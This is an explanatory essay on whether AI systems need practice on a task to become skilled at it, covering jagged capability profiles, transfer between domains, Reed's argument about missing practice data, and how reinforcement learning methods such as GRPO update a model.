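# Does skill in AI systems require practice on the relevant tasks? The argument, the evidence and what it implies for generalisation across domains

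## What do skill, practice and transfer mean for an AI system?

Large language models are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict how text continues. The strongest now write software, prove theorems and operate other programs, but a model may outperform specialists at one task and fail at another that a child could do. Researchers call this a jagged profile and disagree about what causes it.

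Two tests from October and November 2026 show how much an AI system's skill can vary from one kind of task to another. The physicist Suvrat Raju and colleagues collected 50 research problems in theoretical physics for a test called TheoPhysEval. The problems were unpublished, so no model could have read the answers online, and each takes a leading researcher about a day. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and other tools, solved 49 of them at an average computing cost of under three dollars per correct answer, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). Some answers that the physicists had first marked wrong turned out to be right, because the physicists' own solutions contained the error. In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), a test in which nine models, including GPT-6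 Astra, controlled a simulated humanoid robot in household and light industrial tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine, and only five dishes reached the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

Part of that failure probably lies outside the models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that language models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a controller that engineers have already trained. Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* describes a separate experiment with physical robot arms. With better control software, the same OpenAI model went from standing three bottles upright in five out of ten attempts to doing so in ten out of ten. Results are also improving quickly. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, averaged 46.1 points out of 100 on the simulated humanoid, and GPT-6.2 Astra,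 released in November, averaged 71.0.

Observers explain such gains in different ways. Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), which ranks robot-control systems, checks whether general progress could account for them. Among 21 language models, those that score higher on coding tests usually control robots better too, but GPT-6.2 Astra rates 382 points above what its coding scores predict, on a scale where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of outscoring a rival. Playground believes that the labs have started to train their models specifically for robots, though it admits that public results cannot confirm this. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, links the earlier GPT-6 Astra's skill with a robot arm to a jump in spatial reasoning that OpenAI had demonstrated in 3D modelling.

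This disagreement is part of a more general one about whether an AI system becomes good at a task only by training on that task or something close to it, or whether enough varied training can produce an ability that carries over to work the system never trained on.

### How a model acquires its skills

A language model is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic operations whose results depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time so that the network's output moves closer to some target. The source of the target differs from one stage of training to the next.

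In pretraining, a model assigns probabilities to what might come next in a passage, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuation more probable. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) gives a small example of how this could produce a skill. In the puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a grid until they are in order. Bhatia writes each solution as a sentence in a language of 17 symbols. The first 16 symbols in the sentence give the starting board, each later symbol names the tile that moves, and a full stop marks the solved puzzle. A model that predicts the next symbol after the starting board is predicting the next move, and if it can do so for any scrambled board, it has in a sense learned to solve the puzzle.

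Commercial models go through the same process with Wikipedia articles, news stories, computer programs and much else from the internet. Metz (2026), in *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate*, points out that this text contains comparatively little about what happens in the physical world. This may be one reason why doing laundry is harder for a model than physics.

A pretrained model can continue almost any text but does not reliably do what a user asks. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. For a chat assistant, people write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to produce similar answers. The same idea works for robots. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, a designer of robot challenges explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of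 times and engineers then train a model on the recordings. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require a sense of touch, but more video demonstrations were enough.

A model can learn from demonstrations only if somebody is able to give them. Reinforcement learning (RL) removes this limit. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training algorithm makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The model can work through thousands of maths problems this way and pick up methods that no demonstrator showed it. Mathematics suits RL because an answer is right or wrong, and AI performance in the subject has improved greatly. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that five years ago an OpenAI system scored 55% on a grade-school test on which children aged nine to twelve scored 60%. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI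 progress in mathematics* presented a broad range of new results on open mathematical problems, all from one internal model.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so a conversation with one user does not change the network the next user gets. The model can still improve within a session by using instructions, examples or the results of its own earlier attempts, which researchers call in-context learning. This improvement is lost when the session ends unless something written is saved. In the humanoid test, each model had five trial episodes per task and kept only the notes and code it had written. It then faced ten new scenes, starting each one from a copy of those files.

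How much a model gains in context depends heavily on what it can carry forward. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player must work out both the rules and the goal. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the test, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could keep only the notes it chose to write. With the same weights, it scored 99.9% when the software around it also preserved its hidden reasoning from one request to the next.

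### Practice, domains and transfer

For a model, practice is training that changes its weights, either on examples of a task or on its own scored attempts at it. The five trial episodes in the robot test are therefore in-context learning, although Artificial Analysis describes them as practice. Pretraining can include a lot of practice, since the corpus may contain examples of the task, such as worked physics solutions. This makes it hard to show that a model has never practised a task, especially for anyone outside the company that trained it.

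A domain is a family of tasks that share subject matter and methods, such as mathematics, coding or contract law. A task distribution is the range of tasks on which a model is trained or tested, together with how often each kind occurs. The frequencies matter as much as the range. Online photographs of clocks mostly show a few times, such as ten past ten, so a model may memorise those patterns without learning to read the hands. Exame's *IA resolve questões de nível PhD, mas erra ao ler um relógio* (2026) gives this as a partial explanation for a finding in Stanford University's AI Index, published in April 2026, that a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time.

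Whether a model is good in general also depends on the distribution. *On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) defines a model's generality as its expected score across a distribution of tasks. This is the sum of *q*(*t*) × *f*(*t*) over all tasks, where *q*(*t*) is the share of task *t* in the distribution and *f*(*t*) is the model's score on it, between 0 and 1. A model that succeeds on 98% of physics problems and never at laundry has a generality of 0.49 if the two tasks are equally common, and 0.88 if nine tasks in ten are physics. The model is the same in both cases, so calling a model "general" means little without stating the distribution.

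Transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by training on another. To measure it, researchers test a model on task B, train it on task A, and test it on B again. If the score on B rises from 40% to 46%, and nothing else can explain the rise, the transfer is six percentage points. Transfer is negative when training on A makes the model worse at B. The experiment requires control over a model's training, and most published versions use small models with downloadable weights, so they are indirect evidence about the strongest systems.

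Near transfer is transfer to a task that resembles the practised one in content and method. A model would show near transfer if training on Python programming problems improved its JavaScript, since the two languages share most of their logic. Far transfer is transfer to a task that has little in common with the practised one on the surface, such as when a model trained only on mathematics becomes better at finding the weak clause in a contract. Near and far transfer differ by degree, and there is no agreed way to measure how far apart two tasks are.

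In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) distinguishes three degrees of generalisation, the ability to handle situations unlike those already encountered. Local generalisation covers new cases of a known task, such as sorting new photographs of cats and dogs after training on many labelled ones. Broad generalisation covers a whole category of related tasks, including situations the designers did not foresee. Chollet's example is a robot that can walk into any kitchen and make coffee. Extreme generalisation covers entirely new tasks that share only abstract features with earlier ones.

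The physics result is strong evidence that GPT-6 Astra can generalise to new problems, but much weaker evidence of far transfer. The problems were new, so the model cannot have recalled the answers. However, *TheoPhysEval* (2026) automatically grades only the final answer, and well-defined calculations with checkable results suit RL.

### Skill and the efficiency of acquiring it

Chollet argued in 2019 that skill at a task differs from the ability to acquire skills, and that tests of AI had mostly measured skill. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, given what it knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far the test situations differ from that experience. By this definition, if two systems begin with similar knowledge and get the same amount of practice on tasks that neither they nor their developers knew in advance,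 the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

Among people, skill and efficient learning go together. No one is born knowing chess, and a lifetime allows only so many games, so a strong player must have learned efficiently. A machine faces no such limit on practice. Chollet imagines a program that stores situations in a table, each with a suitable action, and responds to anything new by looking up the most similar entry. Given unlimited examples, this program could master any video game. But its ability to generalise is fixed by its rule for judging similarity, and adding entries to the table does not improve it. Developers can therefore raise a system's skill by adding data without improving its ability to generalise, and a high score alone does not show whether they did.

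Chollet's real example was OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top human players. Within days of OpenAI opening it to the public, non-champion players found ways to beat it reliably. It played only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of its more than 100 characters.

Chollet treats the training procedure as the intelligent system and the trained network as its product, a fixed skill. This fitted the game-playing networks of 2019 well but fits current language models less well, because a released model can learn a new game in context, so we can also ask how efficiently the model itself learns. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) measures this by counting the moves a player needs to solve an environment it has not seen before. When run with software that preserved its reasoning, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median person on 96%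 of levels.

However, the count covers only experience within the game, not any practice on similar games during training. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises a related worry that the whole ARC-AGI series may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize describes the result as progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and closed goals.

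### Two pictures of where skill comes from

On one view, skill is a collection built up task by task. A model would then be good at mathematics and coding because it practised each of them, and it would look general because its developers trained it on so many tasks. Skills may share parts, so some near transfer is to be expected, but they don't come from a single growing ability. Chollet traces this view to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, who in 1968 defined the field by the tasks its machines would perform. Chollet also applied it to the models of early 2026, telling Metz that AI lacks general intelligence and has "a lot of different skills". If this is right, robots will load washing machines once someone has trained models on that task or a very similar one, and progress on other tasks will help little.

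The rival view is that varied practice builds one general ability that every task draws on. Dhar and colleagues, who reject this view, define it as the claim that each model has some hidden property and that its score on any task is a function of that property. Chollet compares this ability to physical fitness. Fit people tend to do well at running, swimming and basketball, so results across sports rise and fall together, much as people's scores on different mental tests do. Psychologists call the statistical dimension behind that pattern a general factor. A fit person still has to learn the rules of basketball but needs less training. If models work like this, one that keeps improving at mathematics, coding and physics should need less and less practice for each new task, and should eventually be able to do laundry with only a few trial runs and its own notes.

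## Why think that skill in a domain needs practice in that domain?

If models collect their skills one at a time, something must stop a skill from arriving as a by-product of others. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, tries to explain what does. Reed's main target is the prediction that AI systems will soon improve themselves rapidly from inside a data centre, but the argument starts from two premises about learning in general:

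1. A model cannot become good at most tasks without practising them.
2. AI companies do not have the data that their models would need to practise most tasks.

Together they imply that models will stay weak at most tasks until companies obtain the missing data. Reed then argues that companies cannot simulate this data and will have to collect it by deploying models in the real economy.

Reed offers two observations as evidence that skill in a domain needs practice in that domain. The first is that models' abilities are very uneven. When Reed wrote, a model could outscore Stanford Law graduates on the bar exam, yet it came nowhere near doing a lawyer's job and still lost at tic-tac-toe. The second is that AI companies seem to add skills one by one. They buy RL environments, which combine a task with a grader. Reed cites Mechanize, a company that builds them, which describes an environment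 as the result of one engineer spending a week on one failure noticed in a leading model. Reed thinks companies would not need to work this way if practice in one domain improved models everywhere.

Reed admits that the premise about data is partly a guess. For example, Reed is fairly confident that no AI company has data that would show which of several candidate drones would help Ukraine's war effort most. Reed thinks current models could help engineers design a better drone faster, but doubts that a model could do the whole job without advice from someone at the front, or without feedback from prototypes that crash.

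### Text that describes a task and text that records it

Reed defends the premise about data against the objection that the internet contains text about nearly everything. Most of this text describes tasks, through commentary or advice, and very little pretraining text records the steps by which somebody carried one out. For a negotiation, a description might be a newspaper report or a chapter in a management book. A record would have to include each offer, what each side knew when it made the offer, and how the other side responded. Reed doubts that even perfect prediction of a political biography by Robert Caro would teach a model how to become president.

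Whether a text counts as a record of practice depends on the task. A politician's biography only describes a political career, but it is an example of biographical writing, so a model can learn to write biographies from it. Old exam papers with answers are records of people taking exams. This would explain how a model can pass the bar exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's job.

Reed's fullest example is Dominion, a card game in which players buy cards to build up their own decks. Players have written plenty of strategy advice online. In pretraining, a model reads that advice and learns to predict its wording, so it does well if it writes what a Dominion strategist would write. It never holds five particular cards, chooses what to buy and finds out at the end of the game whether it won. Pretraining doesn't penalise advice that sounds right but loses games. Reed reports that Claude writes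 compellingly about Dominion but isn't great at playing it.

Reed gives no win rates, so the example shows how the gap could arise but not how large it is. Dominion is also a fairly mild case. Good advice on the game comes from people who have played it, so a model that predicts that advice well must learn something about which cards win. And because a program can enforce the rules of a card game, developers who wanted a strong Dominion player could generate as many game records as they liked, which they can't do for elections.

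Reed also compares training language models to trying to train AlphaZero on chess commentary. AlphaZero, a program by the AI company DeepMind, learned chess by playing millions of games against itself. Kamlish, Chocron and McCarthy (2019) tried something close to the commentary method in *SentiMATE*. They started with about 300,000 moves that players had commented on in an online forum. They trained one classifier to identify comments that judged a move and another to label those judgements as favourable or unfavourable, which gave them about 15,000 moves marked good or bad. A neural network then learned to predict the mark from the board before and after the move, and the program used the network's ratings to choose its own moves.

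The program won 81 of 100 games against an opponent that moved at random. It was poor at delivering checkmate, so a strong chess engine picked the winner after 40 moves. It also won both games against DeepChess, a program trained on more than a million moves, which the researchers restricted to looking one move ahead. A competent beginner should win more than 81% of games against random moves, so the commentary taught the program something about chess, but not much. Even this result probably overstates what commentary alone can teach, because every comment was attached to an exact position and move, and Kamlish and colleagues were in effect using the comments to grade recorded moves.

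Translation allows a cleaner comparison. Kalamang is a newly documented language that was absent from the training data of language models, and the linguist who documented it wrote a grammar book of about 500 pages. In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Aycock, Stap and colleagues separated the book's descriptions of the language from its records of translation (translated example sentences and word pairs). They put different parts in the prompt for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored its translations from 0 to 100 by their overlap with a correct version.

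| Material in the prompt | Length in tokens (roughly words) | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 81,300 | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Examples only | 18,300 | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 99,600 | 34.4 | 34.4 |

For translation into Kalamang, the book's examples raised the score by about 1.1 points per thousand tokens and its explanations by about 0.14. The explanations helped a model that had nothing else, but once the model had the examples with word-by-word glosses, the rest of the book added only 0.7 points. Gemini read all this in context, with no change to its weights, so the comparison does not strictly concern practice. But Aycock and colleagues also fine-tuned a small translation model on the example sentences alone, and its score for translation into Kalamang was within 0.2 points of Gemini's with the whole book.

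Other experiments disagree about how much a description of a language helps. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) tested Manchu and found that excerpts from a short grammar made translations slightly worse, while a longer grammar helped a little. *Hire a Linguist!* (2024), also working on Manchu, found a clear benefit. With only a dictionary, its system found the right nouns but often combined them incoherently, and the grammar helped it turn Manchu word order into English word order. Models stronger than those tested in 2024 and early 2025 may well get more out of an explanation.

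### Why code is the exception

In programming, the text available online is nearly a record of the work itself, not just a description of it. The file a programmer uploads to GitHub, a code-sharing site, is the thing the programmer set out to make, so a model that predicts the file's next line is doing a piece of programming. Reed guesses that if the internet had never existed, developers would have needed tens of billions of hours of human labour to make AI as good at coding. Reed thinks most other tasks now lack a comparable supply of examples, and learning more from each example doesn't help a model when there are none.

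Mathematics belongs with code, since a written proof is the finished work. On 20 November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, announced a proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had been open for 167 years. The proof runs to roughly 250,000 pages. In Nautilus' *From Solving to "Digesting"* (2026), a mathematician with 45 years' experience describes the proof and gives an example of what AI might have missed. Compressed sensing, the mathematics behind faster MRI scans, depended on asking the right questions, and the mathematician believes that current models would not have known how to do so. Nobody can rerun that history to test this opinion, but it fits Reed's distinction quite well, since journals publish proofs and much less often describe how somebody chose the question.

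Code is also an incomplete record, since it shows what a programmer wrote but much less of how they decided what to build. Reed thinks this is why companies could not yet hire coding agents outright as software engineers.

Code and mathematics are problematic evidence here because both fields have plentiful records and both let a program check the result, which alone might explain why models do so well. To separate the two explanations, one would look for a field with many records but no easy way to grade new work, such as fiction. Novels are text, just as programs are, so on Reed's account models should have had nearly everything they need to write good ones. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that writing a novel was among the few tasks he had some doubt about, because the result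 is hard to verify.

### Easy paths and hard paths

The worry behind Reed's first premise is older than language models. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a post from 2014, pointed out that programs had won at chess and at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* without general intelligence, and concluded that general intelligence might be much harder to build than people assumed. In its example, a system's power is the product of its scores for social, spatial and scientific ability, each from 0 to 100. A balanced system scoring 10 on each has a power of 1,000, while a lopsided one scoring 100, 5 and 5 has a power of 2,500. If both take the same effort to build, a developer should build the lopsided one.

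In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how the development of general intelligence depends on the training environment. He considered whether a generally intelligent system would score much better in an environment than a narrow one, and whether small improvements would lead towards such a system, since training improves a network in small steps. Ngo's easy paths hypothesis holds that many environments meet both conditions. The hard paths hypothesis holds that such environments are rare, and that training usually gets stuck at a system with narrow, specialised skills.

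Ngo's main argument for hard paths was the history of games. Researchers had expected chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but the systems that mastered them could do little else. DeepMind's MuZero could play 57 Atari games, but *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* notes that it could not have played a 58th. Ngo's explanation is that each training signal measures success on a particular task, so training doesn't directly reward a network for coping with tasks it wasn't trained on.

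Humans evolved the capacity for mathematics in an environment that nobody designed to produce it. Ngo thought this apparent counterexample showed only that a suitable environment can exist. Creatures that evolved in an unsuitable environment could not ask how rare suitable ones are, so we cannot tell from our own case.

Reed's claim could be true without Ngo's. Reed thinks that the data for most tasks is missing, while Ngo asked whether practice on the available tasks would lead to general ability. If easy paths to general ability are common, practice on coding alone might be enough, and the missing records of other work would matter much less.

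Evidence since 2020 supports both sides. OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model released that year, could attempt many tasks after training only to predict text, and Ngo accepted that it made the choice of environment look less important. The strongest models of 2026 are also far less narrow than MuZero. GPT-6 Astra can solve research problems in physics and learn unfamiliar games within a session. But success at one hard task still hasn't meant success at all the others. In the interview *Grant Sanderson* (2026), Patel recalls asking Sanderson, who makes mathematics videos, whether an AI that won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad would be able to do anything a person can. Sanderson had predicted that the gold medal would be one more benchmark. Patel now thinks that this was correct, but adds that AI has obviously improved in a general way as well.

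### A strong version and a weak version

Reed's premise about practice has a strong and a weak version. On the strong version, a model cannot become competent in a domain without practising in it. On the weak version it can, but practice in the domain teaches it far more per unit of effort than practice elsewhere. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, holds something close to the weak version. He thinks models need tasks with checkable results to train on, and then often work well outside those tasks, though less well than on them.

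Some simple algebra shows why the difference matters. Let *h* be the hours a model has practised in a domain, *H* the hours it has practised elsewhere, and *r* the value of an hour elsewhere as a fraction of an hour in the domain. Its effective practice in the domain is then

*E* = *h* + *r* × *H*.

On the strong version *r* is zero, while on the weak version *r* is small but *H* can be very large. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil estimate in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL* (Mechanize, 2025) that RL on the scale of today's pretraining would take roughly 10,000 years of tasks, measured by the time people would need to do them. If *r* were one thousandth, an invented figure, that would be worth ten years of practice in a domain where *h* is zero. In practice *r* would probably fall as the hours add up, because a model eventually learns whatever the other domains have in common with this one.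 Some competence could still arrive without any practice in the domain.

Reed's premise about practice, read literally, is the strong version, qualified only by the word "most". Reed's evidence, however, mainly supports the weak version. A company has a reason to buy an environment for a task whenever that is the cheapest way to improve a model at it, even if practice on other tasks would also have helped. Models' uneven abilities show that practice on one task does not improve all others equally, but it could still improve them to some extent.

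The premise about data concerns what companies own, so it doesn't favour either version, but its consequences depend on which version is true. Reed argues that faster learning cannot help when there is no relevant data. This assumes the strong version, because it counts only data from the domain as relevant. If the weak version is true, a skill takes more time and resources to acquire without that data, but enough practice in other domains could still make up for the lack.

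### What would count against each version

The strong version of the claim is hard to refute because its defenders can attribute any success to hidden practice. If a model does well at a board game that its developers never trained it on, perhaps its pretraining text included transcripts of games. If it does well in a new area of law, perhaps that area belongs to a domain it had already practised. To rule out these replies, researchers must define the domain's boundary before the test and know everything in the training data.

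Researchers can know what data a model was trained on if they train it themselves. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) describes a model trained without any natural-language text. For each training sequence, a program created a new artificial "language", a set of rules for generating symbols, so the model never saw the same one twice. When later given ordinary text, the model learned to predict it as it read. Given numerals, it learned to count, compare quantities and add approximately.

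This is a counterexample to the strong version, at least for modest levels of competence. Rough addition is much simpler than drafting a contract, and a research model like this provides little direct evidence about the strongest systems. The model also needed to read some text before it could predict any, so a defender of the strong version could retreat to the claim that a learner needs examples from the domain, either in training or in the prompt. Under that weaker claim, AI systems still couldn't become skilled at most tasks if, as Reed believes, no such examples exist.

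Researchers could test the weak version by taking two copies of a base model, giving one extra practice in the target domain, putting the same amount of effort into practice elsewhere for the other, and testing both in the target domain. The weak version predicts a large advantage for the first copy. If the advantage were small for many different pairs of domains, the weak version would be false. The unit used to measure effort matters a lot. In the Kalamang experiment, examples were nearly eight times as useful as explanations per token, but if they had taken ten times as much effort to collect, explanations would have been the better use of that effort.

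A more practical test comes from Asterisk's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), in which the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra asked how plausible it was that models trained mostly on games, code and other simulated domains would become good at work for which data is hard to collect, and what signs to look for. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan agreed that people should watch for this kind of transfer. If such models could reliably book travel, for example, without much training on travel applications, that would be strong evidence against the weak version as well as the strong one.

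Believers in general ability can also explain away any failure outside a model's training by saying that the training was not varied enough. Their claim can be tested only if they say in advance how much variety would be enough, and Barnett and colleagues at least give an order of magnitude.

### Could generalisation arrive abruptly?

Many people who reject Reed's conclusion agree that a model trained on a few kinds of task will stay narrow. But they expect models to generalise broadly, perhaps quite suddenly, once the training is varied enough, because they think this has happened before. Amodei's example is the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection of fiction and generalised badly to other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad collection of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei remembers giving it a list of house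 sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, which was a crude form of linear regression (fitting a straight line to data) on an example it had never seen. He thinks RL is now going through the same change, as developers move from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. He says Anthropic builds environments to get this broad generalisation, not to cover every skill.

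The essay *Scaling Hypothesis* suggests that a network with little data can do well by memorising superficial patterns, but that memorising stops working when the problems become hard and varied enough, and the network then has to learn something more general.

Barnett and colleagues apply the same reasoning to RL, which they thought in mid-2025 was far short of the practice it needed. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, had practised on about 600,000 mathematics problems, which would take a person about six years of continuous work at five minutes each. They think RL needs 10,000 years. They accept that RL on a small number of environments generalises poorly, but predict that thousands of varied ones will produce models that adapt quickly to entirely new tasks. So Mechanize, whose week-long repairs Reed cites as evidence for piecemeal progress, expects those repairs to add up to something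 general. Reed acknowledges this in a footnote and is unconvinced. Mechanize has a commercial interest in the prediction, since it builds environments.

Patel asked Amodei why companies pay to teach models how to use particular products such as Slack if models will soon learn new work as they go along. In *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that the whole approach of training on checkable outcomes would be doomed if a human-like learner were close. Reed says that Amodei's answers to Patel all rest on an analogy with GPT-2, and that after more than a year of heavy RL no company had shown convincing evidence that the analogy holds.

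The argument from what companies buy is not very strong, because a company that wanted general ability would also buy many environments to get that breadth. Patel has also become much more optimistic. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, he predicted in November 2026 that by 2030 AI would at least match the best human experts in every field. This doesn't refute the weak version, because labs might reach that level by having AI practise in every field.

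The more GPT-2's success came from training data that already covered the tasks, the stronger Reed's complaint about the analogy seems. Web pages contain lists, tables and worked examples of many kinds, so some of what looked like new ability may have been practice on similar material. The text was also free, whereas somebody has to build and grade each RL environment. Barnett and colleagues hope to reduce that work with "replication training", in which a model rebuilds an existing piece of software and passes if its copy behaves exactly like the original. There is plenty of software to copy, but few other kinds of work come with an original to check against. Barnett and colleagues doubt that models trained this way would necessarily be competent at high-level management, or at planning outside narrow software domains.

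## How does a model practise, and which tasks can it practise?

Reed believes that most tasks lack the data a model would need to practise them, while Barnett and colleagues expect developers to supply much of it by building RL environments. How much developers can supply depends on what RL requires of a task, most of which is visible in a single round of training.

### One round of reinforcement learning

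A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to do mathematics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. For a language model, this means the probabilities it gives to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). "Group relative" means that the algorithm judges each attempt against other attempts at the same task. With a maths problem and a group of eight attempts, one round goes as follows:

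1. The training program picks a problem and gives it to the model.
2. The model writes eight attempts. It chooses each token partly at random, so the attempts differ.
3. A grader compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose that two attempts are correct.
4. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. This gives the attempt's *advantage*.
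5. The algorithm adjusts the weights so that the tokens in an attempt with a positive advantage become slightly more probable, and those in an attempt with a negative advantage slightly less. The size of the push is proportional to the advantage.

The average score in this example is 2/8 = 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong attempt has an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. An older method trained a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the expected score, whereas GRPO uses the group average.

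In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) prove that the strength of the whole update is proportional to the standard deviation, so a group split evenly between right and wrong attempts produces the strongest update. The standard deviation is 0.5 with four correct attempts out of eight, 0.433 with two and 0.33 with one. If a model could only choose between a right and a wrong answer, and the step size were 0.5 (an invented figure), the round above would raise its chance of being right from 25% to about 29%. Training repeats this over many thousands of problems.

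The grader scores only the final answer, so every token in a correct attempt gets the same push, including any mistakes the model later corrected. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) explains why this does less harm than one might expect. Features unrelated to success appear about as often in wrong attempts as in correct ones, so the pushes on them cancel out over many groups of attempts.

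### Behaviour that the model never tries

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so the algorithm has nothing to compare and the weights stay as they are. For a problem that the model solves 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight contain no correct attempt. On a real collection of 215,608 maths problems, Bay and Yearick found that 44% of groups of eight would leave the weights unchanged. With groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, only about 4% would contain no correct attempt at a problem solved 5% of the time.

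Increasing the group size doesn't help if the chance of success is zero. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to RL, describes a training run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the task was far beyond the base model.

In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) tested ways to train a model on a task it always fails. They gave a small open model, with 1.5 billion weights, a list of connections describing a hub with ten branches, each ten points long. The model had to find the path from the hub to a given endpoint, and it never succeeded. Ordinary RL failed, and so did three methods designed for scarce rewards. One of these gives credit for good intermediate steps, but it identifies them by whether attempts that continue from them succeed more often, and no attempt succeeded.

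Adding an equal number of easier problems, with five branches of five points, eventually enabled the model to solve the hard ones too. But this worked only when the easier problems required the same method. When Prakash and Buvanesh used problems with only two branches, the model often explored two branches of the hard problems, then stopped and answered.

In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) measured how rare a behaviour can be before RL fails to reinforce it. They trained very small models from scratch on millions of puzzle games they generated themselves, so they knew exactly how often each behaviour appeared. In a typical game, a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. A good player switches to the hammer after the key fails twice.

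When this switch appeared in 1 of 23 such decisions in the training games, RL with small groups taught it in 9 of 10 runs. When it appeared in 1 of 232 or fewer, none of 90 runs learned it. RL even made the switch rarer, because the key still earned rewards most of the time. But with four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch at the 1-in-232 level. A run had an even chance of learning the switch when its training was expected to include about 35 groups in which an attempt switched and won. That figure is specific to this puzzle, and the largest model had 85 million weights, so it is weak evidence about the strongest systems. More generally, a developer with a larger budget can reinforce rarer behaviour.

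The experiment also shows that RL can reinforce something broader than the action that earned the reward. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one type of obstacle, yet its probability of switching there rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned to switch tools after the usual one fails. This is near transfer, because all the obstacles worked the same way, but it means that a model doesn't have to try every particular action for RL to teach it.

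A language model's first successes at a task come mostly from what it learned in pretraining. Developers often add a stage called mid-training, in which the model learns to predict text that resembles the tasks it will practise. In controlled experiments reported in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), mid-training followed by RL beat RL alone by 10.8% on hard problems unlike the training data, for the same amount of computing. This makes the shortage of records that Reed describes more serious, because a developer with no examples of a task may also lack a model good enough to start practising it.

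### How much a pass or fail can teach

Measured in bits, RL gives a model far less information to learn from than pretraining does, according to the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model gets feedback on every token it predicts. Models choose from 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, so each one can provide at most about 16 bits of information. Late in pretraining, the model already predicts much of the text, and Ord estimates that about 3 bits per token remain. In RL with a pass or fail score, the model gets at most one bit per attempt, and only after finishing it. DeepSeek-R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on a difficult maths contest, which is less than one bit per 10,000 tokens.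 For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, Ord guesses that an attempt takes about a million tokens.

A score does not always carry a full bit either. If the model passes with probability *p*, the score carries

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

bits. Patel used this formula in an earlier Dwarkesh Podcast essay to argue that RL is most informative when the model passes about half the time. At a 25% pass rate, as in the worked example, a score carries 0.81 bits, and at 1% it carries 0.08. The eight attempts together therefore provide about 6.5 bits. If each were 10,000 tokens long, the model would have written 80,000 tokens to get them, and pretraining on the same number of tokens would offer up to 240,000 bits.

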